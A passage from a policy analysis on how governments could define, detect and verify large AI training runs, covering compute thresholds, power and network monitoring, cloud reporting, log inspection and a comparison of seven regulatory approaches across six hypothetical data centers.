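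Measures of power are easier for outsiders to check than measures of computing, since a utility knows how much power it delivers. They also need revising less often. But they are an even weaker indicator of a site's purpose, and none of these three laws gives officials a right to find out which models a site trains.

### Regulating the model instead

Legislators have mostly defined the advanced AI models they want to regulate by the computing used to train them. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer must evaluate it, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. Unlike the presumption in the MIRI draft, this one concerns the model's abilities rather than the developer's aim, and the developer may contest it.

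California's governor vetoed the state's first attempt, Senate Bill 1047, in 2024. A narrower law took effect in January 2026 and covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. All covered developers must report critical incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties, including publishing safety plans.

A model threshold avoids several of the problems of defining a site. It applies whether a developer owns its chips, rents them or divides the work among three cities, and a film studio with 10,000 accelerators has nothing to report. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, says that developers can estimate training compute before they start and others can verify it afterward. It recommends using the threshold to identify models for closer examination and providing a way to update it.

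The total still depends on what regulators count. Estimates usually cover only the final main training run, but the AI Act also includes fine-tuning and the computing used to generate synthetic training data. Senate Bill 1047 would have treated a covered model fine-tuned with more than 3 × 10^25 operations as a new model. Ability also does not rise smoothly with computing. According to the same article, early versions of the language model GPT-3 could barely do arithmetic until training reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when their scores jumped.

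The larger weakness is that regulators learn of training runs from the developers. If a company hides a run, the regulator has no model to examine and must work out which sites could have done the training. At half of peak speed, 10,000 H100s would reach the European threshold in about 23 days. With a list of clusters of that size, the regulator would know where to look, even if the sites only had to register.

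### Where the talks stand

No government has agreed to a cluster threshold in an international agreement. The Paris Call, signed by a group of governments and companies on November 9, 2026, contains no threshold for clusters or models. The signatories promise common methods for evaluating "frontier models", a term the text does not define, and alert systems for serious incidents (Government of the Netherlands, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). Developers promise to be able to shut down models under their control, including during training, and to support independent evaluations "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the call lacks teeth (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026).

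The call describes verification as urgent, but its commitments all concern models and companies, and none requires anyone to declare a data center. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026) listed six governments and ten companies as signatories at first. The Dutch government's list has nine of each, including the governments of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and the companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Neither list includes the United States, China, Google or Meta.

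Washington and Beijing have held separate talks. Their first AI dialogue took place in September 2026 (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*), and they then agreed to make it regular and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council calls it the "AI Dialogue" (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*). The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so an American promise about superintelligence could cover a spam filter, while the MIRI draft uses the word for a system able to destroy humanity. Negotiators would have to agree on a definition before they could agree on which sites to regulate.

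When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on November 19, Trump opposed global rules on AI and Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on "minimum guardrails". U.S. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders also agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how that would work.

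An agreement about who makes military decisions is a rule about use, and nobody could check it by counting chips. Checking it would require access to command systems, which the United States and China guard more closely than their data centers. Chips remain a subject of rivalry, since BIS tightened its export controls in the week of the summit. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

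## Checking what an AI data center is used for (2023–2026)

A regulator can use a size threshold to decide which AI data centers to watch, but the chips in any of them could be training a new model, answering customers' questions or simulating the weather. Researchers have proposed several ways to find out which, and the methods that reveal more also put more of the operator's secrets at risk. Power meters reveal the least, network measurements and cloud companies' bills reveal more, and logs, re-runs of declared work and reports from inside the chips reveal the most. Experiments published in 2026 tested some of these methods against attempts to cheat, but only on single machines, small groups of machines or simulated data centers.

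### Recognizing training by its power draw

In each step of a training run, the accelerators calculate together at high power, then exchange results at lower power. This cycle repeats roughly once a second. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of the strain on power systems, compares a training site to a large industrial plant that runs near full power for days or months. An inference site's load varies more randomly.

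*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* tested whether a single meter on a whole site could detect the rhythm of training in the site's power use. The researchers had no power records from a real site, so they simulated them. A meter taking two readings a second was enough if the operator did not try to hide the training. Of eight ways of hiding it, only one defeated the method. In small-scale tests, an operator using that one needed 93 to 267 percent more computing to train a model equally well.

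Measurements on a single chip show more detail. Gargiulo and Kulp achieved their 97 percent accuracy with five-second recordings of the current into one Nvidia H200, which ran 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. The easiest moment to recognize was the update, when the chip changes the model's weights. They then disguised training as inference in four ways, which slowed the training by 28 to 69 percent. Their program recognized three of the disguises almost every time, even without earlier examples of them.

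*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tests a program that looks for AI training in chips' own readings, such as power, temperature and memory use. The program was tested on 20 ways of disguising training, each of which it had not seen before, and it detected 15 of them at least 90 percent of the time. It also wrongly flagged about 3 percent of ordinary runs that were not training. At that rate, a hall of 10,000 chips doing only permitted work would produce about 300 false alarms in each round of checks.

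All these methods look for training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) instead tested whether a chip was doing what its operator had declared. The declared work was reading prompts, generating text and idling. A program built a baseline from recordings of this work and flagged anything that looked different. It needed no examples of forbidden work and detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds.

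| Study | What it measured | Data | Categories | Result on ordinary work | Result on disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* | Power of a whole site | Simulated | Training or declared inference | At least 96% of training detected, 1% false alarms | As little as 27% detected in five minutes, but at least 87% over a day |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current into one H200 | 930 ordinary and 680 disguised recordings | Training, inference or non-AI work | 97% accuracy | At least 99% detected for three disguises and 48–88% for the fourth, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
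| Rahman and Tajdari | Readings from nine types of GPU | 1,404 runs | Training or other work | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% accuracy on the hardest cases |
| Kimpson | Current into one H200 | 23.4 hours of recordings | Declared or undeclared work | One false alarm in 8.8 hours | At least 99.9% detected |

These results are better than some experts had expected. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI, suggested that an operator might evade such checks by training 20 percent more slowly. Most of the disguises tested in 2026 caused a larger slowdown than that and still failed. But none of the experiments tested an operator with a government's resources, which is the kind Scher and Thiergart had in mind.

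An alarm from Kimpson's monitor means only that the work differs from what the operator declared. Undeclared scientific computing triggered it as readily as training did. The monitor therefore suits a rule that requires operators to declare everything. It would work much less well for a cloud company with thousands of customers, because inspectors would need a recording of every declared kind of work. Kimpson tested only three declared kinds, all with one small model.

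The baseline can also be wrong because of mistakes or cheating. When Kimpson left idle time out of it, the monitor raised alarms almost constantly while the chip was idle, so an inspector would notice the mistake. But if an operator manages to train while inspectors record the baseline, the monitor may treat training as normal and raise no alarm. Kimpson recommends that inspectors supervise the recordings and regularly test the monitor with known training runs, including ones that closely resemble the declared work.

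### How much hidden work a power meter can rule out

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, asked how much undeclared computing a chip could do before its total energy use looked suspicious. On Nvidia A100 accelerators, they found that a half-precision (16-bit) operation took between 1.10 and 2.19 trillionths of a joule, depending mostly on the numbers involved, so an inspector would have to accept any total consistent with that range. An 8-bit operation could take as little as 0.51 trillionths of a joule.

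Suppose the declared work takes up 42 percent of a chip's half-precision capacity. If it used the least possible energy and the inspector allowed for the most, the difference could power hidden 8-bit work equal to 0.90 of that capacity (0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51). Uncertainty about the chip's idle power adds 0.26. The total of 1.16 would just fit in the remaining 58 percent of the chip's time, because 8-bit operations run twice as fast (0.58 × 2).

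On these figures, the meter could in the theoretical worst case miss more work than the chip could do openly in the whole period. In a test, the researchers hid work equal to 41% of the chip's capacity.

Power readings are much more useful if inspectors can also re-run the declared work and measure how much energy it needs. The bound then falls from 1.16 to 0.34, and to 0.059 with further assumptions about the hidden work and the chip's idle power. But inspectors must know the chip's clock speed to get these lower bounds, and Kimpson and colleagues found no deployable way to check it. If they don't know it, the bound is still about 1.

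The calculation does not cover a whole site. If 0.059 applied to a cluster of 10,000 H100s, the hidden work could still reach about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP a year, above the European Union's threshold of 10^25. Power measurements are therefore better for identifying the kind of work a chip is doing than for measuring the amount.

### Network traffic and cloud bills

Accelerators in a large training run constantly exchange model updates, while a group that answers text questions sends out little except text. A device that measures only traffic volume can detect this difference without exposing the content. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* suggests fitting existing data centers with tamper-detecting meters for power and traffic, but notes that the meters could not show what the chips were computing. Baker and colleagues describe a more intrusive device, a network tap,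 which intercepts the data itself so that a secure computer can compare it with the declared work.

Cloud companies already know something about their customers' work because they bill for it. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) argues that a customer who rents many accelerators joined by fast links is much more likely than others to be training a large model. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, propose that cloud companies report each customer's total computing twice a year:

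FLOP = peak speed × share of peak achieved × seconds of use × number of accelerators

A customer who rented 2,000 H100s for 30 days and reached half of peak speed would have used about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP. If the same customer did this with five cloud companies, the total would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, above the European threshold, but each company would have records of only about a quarter of the threshold.

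The number of chips in each job is an even worse signal, because a customer can also divide one project into many small jobs at a single cloud company. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want cloud companies to share information about customers, as financial firms do to detect fraud. Rahman and Tajdari add that combining records works only if each company can recognize training on its own machines. Otherwise the pieces of a divided project look like unrelated work.

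Bills also don't show whether a customer's stated purpose is true. Auditors could compare it with the customer's business and ask, for example, why a small biology laboratory needs so much computing. Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of this check as low, because a determined buyer can set up or acquire a company whose business would explain the computing.

### Signed logs and re-running declared work

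An operator's own logs can describe every job. Scher and Thiergart discuss a registry that would record everything needed to repeat a training run, including the data, the settings and periodic copies of the weights. To let inspectors detect later changes, the operator could give them a cryptographic commitment for each entry as it is made. A commitment is a short code calculated from the data that does not reveal the data but no longer matches if anyone alters it.

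A commitment can show that an entry has not changed, but not that it was true to begin with. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from an Oxford University research center, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose two ways to tie commitments to what the machines actually processed. Security features in the chips could generate the commitments, or inspected network devices could generate them for all the traffic passing through those devices.

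In the 1990s, American officials were meant to read the logs of exported supercomputers. An AI data center's logs would be far too large for that, even if they were honest. Inspectors would instead repeat a random sample of the recorded work on trusted computers and compare the results. Suppose a forbidden run required the operator to falsify 200 entries, and inspectors repeated 2 percent of all entries. If repeating a false entry always exposed it, the chance of missing all 200 would be less than 2 percent (0.98^200). For a cluster of 10,000 chips, repeating that much work would take about 200 similar chips running full time.

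Rerunning a computation is not yet a reliable way to check it. The same model can give slightly different results from the same input, and an operator might write code or choose data to pass the check. Baker and colleagues outline ways to make results repeatable but list detecting such deceptive code and data as an unsolved research problem.

Inspectors must also establish that nothing is missing from the log. In "compute accounting", the operator shows that verified jobs take up so much of the chips' time that too little remains for a violation. If the operator of 10,000 H100s could not account for 5 percent of their time over a year, the chips could have performed about 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP in that time at half of peak speed, just under the European threshold. The operator of a cluster ten times as large would have to account for all but 0.5 percent of its time to offer the same assurance.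 The accounting is harder in practice because training programs often repeat calculations to save memory, and an operator could hide other work in the difference between the computation a job needs and the computation its chips perform.

The accounts are also useless if the chips are elsewhere. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment alleging that three men connected with the server maker Super Micro smuggled servers to China, then passed off non-working replicas with copied serial numbers as the originals. Inspectors would therefore have to count the equipment and check that it runs.

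### Reports from inside the chip

A chip could report its own work in more detail than any outside device. Some leading accelerators already offer confidential computing, which lets two parties run agreed code on private data and see only the result. An inspector could use it to test a model without seeing its weights. The readings Rahman and Tajdari used are less secure because they pass through software the operator controls, so the operator could forge them or replay old ones unless the hardware protected them.

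Rival governments would also have to trust the chip. Harack and colleagues point out that nobody can check the whole structure of a finished leading-edge chip without destroying it, so one government might fear that another had arranged for a hidden function in it. Adding new reporting features might require help from companies such as Nvidia and Huawei, and chips with those features would take years to become a large share of those in use. A device outside the chip can be much simpler, and both sides could inspect it or build it together.

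### Three assessments of what is feasible

Three main assessments from 2024 and 2025 conclude that governments could eventually verify compliance with rules on AI computing, but that most of the technology is not ready.

| | Baker and colleagues | Scher and Thiergart | Harack and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activities covered | Work that uses thousands of chips for several months | Large training runs, possibly divided among small sites | Data center computing in general, including small sites |
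| Feasibility | Plausible answers to every problem identified, but many are untested | Likely feasible with strong political will and access to sites | Not feasible today, but feasible after about five years of serious effort |
| Quickest options | Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work | Site inspections, access to code, limits on links between chips | Devices outside the chips, perhaps after several months of focused work |
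| Slower options | Security features in chips, network taps and sensors | Secure processors beside chips in under two years, or built into chips in perhaps three to five | New features built into chips, after several years |
| Protection of secrets | Trusted clusters that analyze data confidentially | Re-running that reveals only whether a declaration is correct | A neutral data center that the parties build and guard together |

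Baker and colleagues call their six methods "layers" because each should be able to detect violations on its own. The layers are security features in chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence gathering. The last three could begin soonest because they need little new technology. Their value depends on whether people who know about a violation are willing to reveal it, and Baker and colleagues do not claim to know how often that would happen.

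Harack and colleagues' estimate of "several months" is the most optimistic in the table, but it covers only designing, building and deploying the devices. Governments would also need a neutral data center that neither side could spy on. The 2026 power experiments support part of Harack and colleagues' case, since outside sensors recognized workloads on a single chip. The experiments also showed how much the sensors depend on re-running declared work, which is harder.

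All three assessments treat secrecy as a serious obstacle. The most informative checks require access to code and weights, which Scher and Thiergart say governments may come to guard as closely as the locations of nuclear weapons. Re-running can in principle reveal nothing except whether a declaration is correct, but a security flaw in the computers doing it could expose the secrets they hold. Baker and colleagues also worry about giving too much power to whoever runs the system, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

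### Limiting what the hardware can do

Governments could also make a forbidden use impractical. Scher and Thiergart think limiting the links between groups of chips is especially promising. In their example, 128 accelerators have fast links to one another but only a slow link to everything else.

The bandwidth limit relies on training needing far more traffic between groups of chips than inference does. A group that generates 100,000 word fragments a second and sends each as 32 bits needs 3.2 million bits per second, so an outside link of 10 million bits per second is ample. Training a model with 100 billion weights might require sending 1.6 trillion bits at each step. That would take 44 hours over the same link, while a normal step takes about a second.

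Each group could still train alone. At half of peak speed, 128 H100s do about 2 × 10^24 FLOP a year, so they would take five years to reach the European threshold and about 50 to reach California's 10^26. Methods of training across distant sites that need less frequent exchanges would weaken the limit by making it easier for several groups to cooperate.

Inspectors could check the network equipment and install cameras without reading any code, and operators could keep their existing chips. Like a bomber without a bomb bay, such a cluster would lack a feature that the restricted job needs, in this case fast connections. An operator could add them by installing faster cables, so the monitoring would have to continue.

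The main drawback is that an operator could no longer switch the hall between inference and large training runs as demand changed. The limit could also hinder permitted work on images and video, which involves more data than text.

Another proposal puts a secure processor next to each accelerator or server, inside an enclosure that destroys the accelerator if anyone tampers with it. The processor could compare the chip's memory with the declared work or control which other chips it communicates with. It could also require a license that a regulator renews only if the operator's records are in order. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and add it to existing chips. Among experts consulted by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, the most optimistic expected hardware checks that would work between rival states to take two years and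 tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic thought them impossible.

### Is training still the right activity to regulate?

Most rules and proposals focus on training because it creates a model's abilities. But developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to favor what worked. Making these attempts is inference, which can take up much of the computing. Companies also run thousands of AI agents at once to do research, without changing any weights. The table describes three hypothetical companies with 10,000 accelerators each.

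| What the company does | What the chips appear to be doing | Computing that counts as training |
|---|---|---|
| Trains a new model on text | Training | All of it |
| Uses 9,000 chips to make attempts and 1,000 to update the model | Mostly inference | 10% or 100%, depending on whether the rule counts the attempts |
| Runs thousands of agents to do research | Inference | None |

A regulator could count any computing whose output goes into training a model, much as the EU AI Act counts the computing used to make synthetic training data. But a power meter can't show where a chip's output went. Inspectors would need logs or access to the network, so this broader legal definition would require more intrusive checks.

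*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the distinction between training and inference may become an unreliable boundary for rules as models gain more from longer reasoning and further adaptation after training. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026), a paper on data centers and the electricity grid, reports that inference uses less than half of AI's computing energy but expects it to overtake training. Research by AI agents also creates a problem for training thresholds. If agents discover a method that halves the computing needed for a given ability, the next model becomes easier to train below the threshold, yet the agents' own work does not count toward it.

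There are still good reasons to regulate training. Agents depend on the abilities of the model they run, so limiting training also limits what agents can do. Large training runs are rarer than uses of finished models, and the 2026 experiments show that they leave signs outsiders can measure. A rule on inference, by contrast, could affect any business that uses a chatbot. Harack and colleagues argue that strict control of even one stage of AI development and use can be valuable.

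To regulate inference, governments would have to account for every running copy of a model. Scher and Thiergart suggest starting with security strong enough to keep the weights from leaving a data center, and then monitoring that data center closely. Knowing where a model runs would still not reveal what its agents are working on. Two groups of agents could use the same model on identical chips, one answering customers' complaints and the other designing a more capable AI system. To tell them apart, an inspector would need to know what the agents were reading and writing, which would include the company's trade secrets and its customers' private information.

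## Seven approaches applied to six compute facilities

Each regime described so far dealt with different equipment, so their records are hard to compare. This section instead applies their methods to the same six sites. The sites are imaginary, but most of their figures come from real ones in late 2026.

Suppose a rule requires safety oversight of any site where someone trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California's law. Three of the six sites meet that description. If the rule also covered running powerful models, it would include the serving site below, and some of the verdicts would change.

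### The facilities

The training campus resembles OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, which Oracle owns. OpenAI trains its most advanced models there. Epoch AI estimates that Abilene has 824 MW of computing equipment, equivalent to 1,019,000 H100s. Each building holds 50,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*. OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026) describes 800 Gbit/s network interfaces and a layout that can connect about 131,000 GPUs through only two layers of switches.

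The serving site has the same chips and network but only runs finished models. The closest real case is Colossus 1. When Anthropic rented the site, it said the more than 220,000 GPUs there would directly improve capacity for subscribers to its chatbot, Claude. Anthropic also trains models on Nvidia GPUs, so the same kind of machine can be used for training or serving.

The science supercomputer simulates weather and physics, and its size is hard to state in H100-equivalents. LineShine led the November ranking of supercomputers, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). Its theoretical peak is 2.736 × 10^18 FLOP/s in double precision, as ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026) reports. By total processing performance, that speed alone equals about 11,000 H100s (2,736,000 × 64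 ÷ 15,840). But it would take 80,000 H100s to match the same double-precision peak. The imaginary science supercomputer falls between these figures, at 40,000 H100-equivalents.

The cloud region has 80,000 H100-equivalents, close to the 84,000 that Epoch AI estimates for Oracle's site at Batam, Indonesia. It has 3,000 customers, one of whom rents 20,000 accelerators for four months and trains a model just above the limit. The university cluster has 64 H100s, worth about $2 million at 2025 prices.

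The linked sites are four rented halls that one company uses to train a single model. Such halls are in demand. *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* (Uko, 2026) reports that the two developers wanted sites of 20 to 30 MW while larger ones were under construction.

Training across distant sites is difficult. Oracle's cluster design for Abilene keeps the chips within a two-kilometer radius to limit delays, according to IT Brief New Zealand. SpaceX, which gained Colossus 1 by acquiring xAI, had trouble connecting that site to two campuses more than 16 km away, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Constantin's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (2026). The sites also had different generations of chips, and the faster chips had to wait for the slower ones, according to 凤凰网科技's *SpaceX对外出租AI算力内幕曝光* (2026).

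The imaginary company uses one type of chip and lets each hall train separately for 500 steps before combining results. For a model with 100 billion weights, each exchange sends 1.6 trillion bits, which takes 4 seconds over a 400 Gbit/s line. If a step takes a second, the exchanges add less than 1 percent to training time, though the model may learn somewhat less from each step.

| Facility | H100-equivalents | Computing equipment | Links between servers | Users | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP at half of peak speed | Trains above the limit? |
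|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training campus | 1,000,000 | 800 MW | 800 Gbit/s | One developer | 2.3 days | Yes |
| Serving site | 1,000,000 | 800 MW | 800 Gbit/s | One developer, millions of subscribers | 2.3 days | No |
| Science supercomputer | 40,000 | 30 MW | 400 Gbit/s | Hundreds of research teams | 58 days | No |
| Cloud region | 80,000 | 80 MW | 400 Gbit/s | 3,000 customers | 29 days, or 117 for the largest customer | Yes, one customer |
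| University cluster | 64 | Under 0.1 MW | 400 Gbit/s | Several hundred students and staff | 100 years | No |
| Linked sites | 4 × 30,000 | 4 × 25 MW | 800 Gbit/s inside, 400 Gbit/s between sites | One developer | 20 days | Yes |

### The verdicts

In the table below, "if honest" marks a verdict that depends on an honest operator or, in the cloud region, an honest customer.

| Approach | Training campus | Serving site | Science supercomputer | Cloud region | University cluster | Linked sites |
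|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment list | Covered | Wrongly covered | Wrongly covered | Covered | Wrongly covered | Covered |
| Capacity threshold | Covered | Wrongly covered | Excluded | Missed | Excluded | Missed |
| Visible hardware difference | Covered | Wrongly covered | Wrongly covered | Covered | Excluded | Covered |
| Operator's declaration | Covered if honest | Excluded if honest | Excluded if honest | Undecided | Excluded | Covered if honest |
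| Exporter's knowledge | Covered if honest | Excluded if honest | Excluded if honest | Missed | Excluded | Missed |
| General-purpose criterion | Covered if honest | Undecided | Excluded if honest | Undecided | Excluded | Covered if honest |
| Inspection with logs | Covered | Excluded if honest | Excluded | Covered if honest | Excluded | Undecided |

### Tests of the hardware

*Equipment list.* A rule covering any site with an accelerator above the American export limit would cover all six facilities. Three of these would be errors, because harmless sites buy the same chips as AI developers. *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (Roach, 2026) reports that Lux, a new US Energy Department supercomputer, uses AMD's MI355X accelerators. *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (Shilov, 2026) links the small number of new machines in the ranking to AI data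 centers buying up the hardware. Covering the university is the clearest error, because its cluster would need a century to reach the limit, but the list has no minimum quantity that would exclude it.

*Capacity threshold.* The table uses the 2023 executive order's threshold of about 100,000 H100-equivalents at one site. The serving site is as large as the training campus, so any threshold that covers one covers both. The threshold misses the cloud region, which is too small, and the four linked halls, because it counts each one separately. Lowering it to 25,000 would cover every relevant site but also the science supercomputer, which is larger than any of the linked halls. If the regulator counted the four halls as one site, a threshold of 60,000 would leave the serving site as the only error, but the regulator would have to know that the halls work together.

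Outsiders would also struggle to tell whether the cloud region is above the threshold. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), about 80 percent of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. An estimate of 80 MW could therefore mean a true value anywhere from 57 to 112 MW, a range that includes the threshold. Sites can also rank differently by power than by computing capacity. Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, has more power than Abilene (1,037 MW against 824 MW) but less computing capacity (818,000 H100-equivalents against 1,019,000).

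The order's network condition might even have excluded the training campus. It applied to networks faster than 100 Gbit/s, and OpenAI splits each 800 Gbit/s interface into eight parallel networks of 100 Gbit/s. A lawyer could argue that none of the eight exceeded the limit.

*Visible hardware difference.* This approach regulates a site unless it visibly lacks something that large training runs need. The table uses the proposal to allow fast links only within groups of 128 accelerators. The university is exempt because it has fewer than 128. The science supercomputer is regulated because its simulations also exchange data constantly, for instance between neighboring blocks of the atmosphere, and so need fast links across larger groups.

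The serving site could work with slow links between groups, but its owner bought fast ones so that the site could be switched to other work. Some companies do buy separate hardware for inference. OpenAI has contracted with the chipmaker Cerebras for 750 MW of what it calls a "dedicated low-latency inference solution", according to Converge Digest. Cerebras makes each chip from a whole silicon wafer, so an inspector could easily recognize one. But the chips can also train models, so, like the fins on a B-52H, they would be poor evidence of purpose.

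### Tests of what people know and say

*Operator's declaration.* If every operator is honest, declarations classify five of the six facilities correctly. The exception is the cloud region, whose operator knows that a customer has rented 20,000 accelerators but not what the customer is computing. Even the largest AI sites can have this problem. Epoch AI lists three users at Colossus 2, and SpaceX also sells computing capacity to the developer Reflection AI for $150 million a month (Constantin 2026, *SpaceX Reflection AI deal*).

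If operators lie, only the university's verdict is reliable, because it does not depend on what operators say. The training campus's operator could declare it a serving site, and a regulator who looked only at the machines could not disprove this.

*Exporter's knowledge.* Suppose the six facilities import their chips, and a seller needs a license if it knows the buyer will train models above the limit. A seller to the training campus would know this from the developer's announcements. A seller to the cloud region would not know, because the cloud customer arrived after the chips did. The rule would also miss the linked sites, because the seller would see four ordinary orders from four landlords.

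The seller's knowledge also goes out of date, as it would have when Colossus 1 changed tenants. Anthropic can leave on three months' notice, according to IT之家's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026), so the site's use could change again within months.

*General-purpose criterion.* The types and quantities of chips have to fit a permitted purpose. The clause on types helps the science supercomputer because simulations need fast 64-bit arithmetic. A buyer who claimed to study the weather with chips that had no 64-bit circuits would have to explain that choice.

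The clause on quantities does not settle the case of the serving site. If each H100-equivalent generates 300 word fragments a second, a million would generate about 26 trillion a day, or 29,000 for each of the 900 million people who, OpenAI says, use ChatGPT every week. That is far more than most conversations need, but an AI agent writing software could use it up quickly. UNSCOM could show that Iraq's hospital supplies were too large, but an inspector could not show that this site was too big. If a tenth of the chips were surplus, they could train a model above the limit in 23 days.

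The criterion does not settle whether the cloud region is covered, because the region's 3,000 customers have different purposes and its total quantity of chips fits the business of renting computers. The criterion would work better if it applied to each customer separately. It covers the linked sites however the company divides its chips among them, but only if the company admits what the chips are for, because each hall's 30,000 H100-equivalents would look reasonable for a chatbot.

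### Inspection with access to logs

At the training campus, inspectors could see the run in the logs and confirm it with power readings. At the serving site, they would have to establish that no such run took place. A run would take only 2.3 days, or 0.6 percent of the site's computing in a year, so the operator would have to account for more than 99.4 percent of that computing. Epoch AI notes that AI data centers typically draw 60 to 80 percent of their power capacity on average because of idle time and maintenance. Inspectors would therefore need evidence that idle chips were idle, as well as records of what the busy ones did.

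The science supercomputer is much easier to clear, because a forbidden run would take up 16 percent of its year. A customer in the cloud region would need about 6,400 H100-equivalents for a whole year to reach the limit. The region has room for at most 12 customers of that size, so its total number of customers matters less than it seems. But a dishonest customer could divide the work among many accounts, so the verdict for the cloud region depends on customers being honest.

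At the linked sites, inspectors who visited one hall would find a run of 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, a quarter of the limit, and a data line to another location. Traffic on that line might reveal that the hall was sharing the run with others. The halls would exchange results in a four-second burst about every eight minutes, which would average about 3 Gbit/s, while a hall of this size that served only text would send about 0.3 Gbit/s. The company could explain the difference by claiming to serve images or video, so inspectors would have to visit the other halls to be sure.

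### Declare at a low threshold, inspect at a high one

Suppose anyone who controls at least 1,000 H100-equivalents must declare them, whether they own or rent the chips and however many sites they use. Inspectors visit anyone who declares more than 50,000. The university has no duties, and the science center only has to file a declaration. Inspectors visit the training campus, the serving site and the cloud region, where they can reach the verdicts in the table's last row.

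This combination classifies all six facilities correctly if everyone is honest. Its weak point is the linked sites, whose operator could avoid inspection by declaring them as four unrelated halls of 30,000. Random visits would reduce the problem. If inspectors visited a tenth of the sites below the upper threshold each year, they would have a 34 percent chance of visiting at least one of the four halls (1 − 0.9^4).

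Operators prepare the declarations at their own expense. BIS estimated in 2024 that this would take at most 15 companies a total of 5,000 hours a year, or at least 330 hours each. The regulator is responsible for finding violations and pays for the search unless it charges fees. If all 99 sites in Epoch AI's database needed inspection, and four inspectors each spent ten days at every site each quarter, the work would take about 15,800 inspector-days a year, or 72 full-time inspectors. At $250,000 each, including travel and overhead, they would cost $18 million a year.

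Re-running the work to check the logs could cost much more. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing at Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, according to IT之家. Repeating 2 percent of that work would cost about $25 million a month, so checking one contract for a month could cost more than a year of inspectors for every site. Inspectors could reduce the bill by sampling less, but would then take longer to catch a small violation.

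Costs would also rise as the industry grew if the thresholds stayed the same. Total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, or nearly 11-fold in two years, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*.

### Presume regulated use and let the operator rebut it

A regulator could instead presume that any site above 10,000 H100-equivalents trains models above the limit unless the operator proves otherwise. To do so, the operator would have to account for enough of the year's computing that the remainder could not reach 10^26 FLOP. The MIRI draft treaty's presumption about unauthorized training, by contrast, allows no rebuttal.

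| Facility | Share of the year's computing to account for | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Training campus | 99.4% | The operator accepts regulation |
| Serving site | 99.4% | Regulated until the operator installs meters or slows the links |
| Science supercomputer | 84% | Excluded, after the center submits its records |
| Cloud region | 92% | Regulated because of one customer |
| University cluster | None | Below the threshold |
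| Linked sites | 95% if counted together, 79% if counted separately | Regulated only if counted together |

The standard is easiest for small sites to meet. A film studio with 10,000 H100s would need 234 days to train a model above the limit, so it would have to account for only a little more than a third of its computing each year. Requiring every site to explain the same percentage would work badly. If the serving site had to explain only 95 percent of its computing, the unexplained 5 percent would be enough for nearly eight training runs above the limit.

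The linked sites could still escape regulation if the standard applied to each hall separately, because an operator could leave 21 percent of the hall's year unexplained and the joint run takes about 5 percent. To prevent this, the regulator would have to set the standard by the total computing that a company controls, which again requires knowing who rents which hall. The presumption does remove one advantage of silence, since a hall is regulated automatically if its operator explains nothing.

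The serving site's owner would pay the most to show that its site is harmless. It could either install meters, keep complete logs and pay to have work re-run, or slow the links between groups of accelerators and let inspectors check the cables. Slower links would cost less to verify but would make the site harder to rent out, which is a serious problem because the current tenant can leave on three months' notice.

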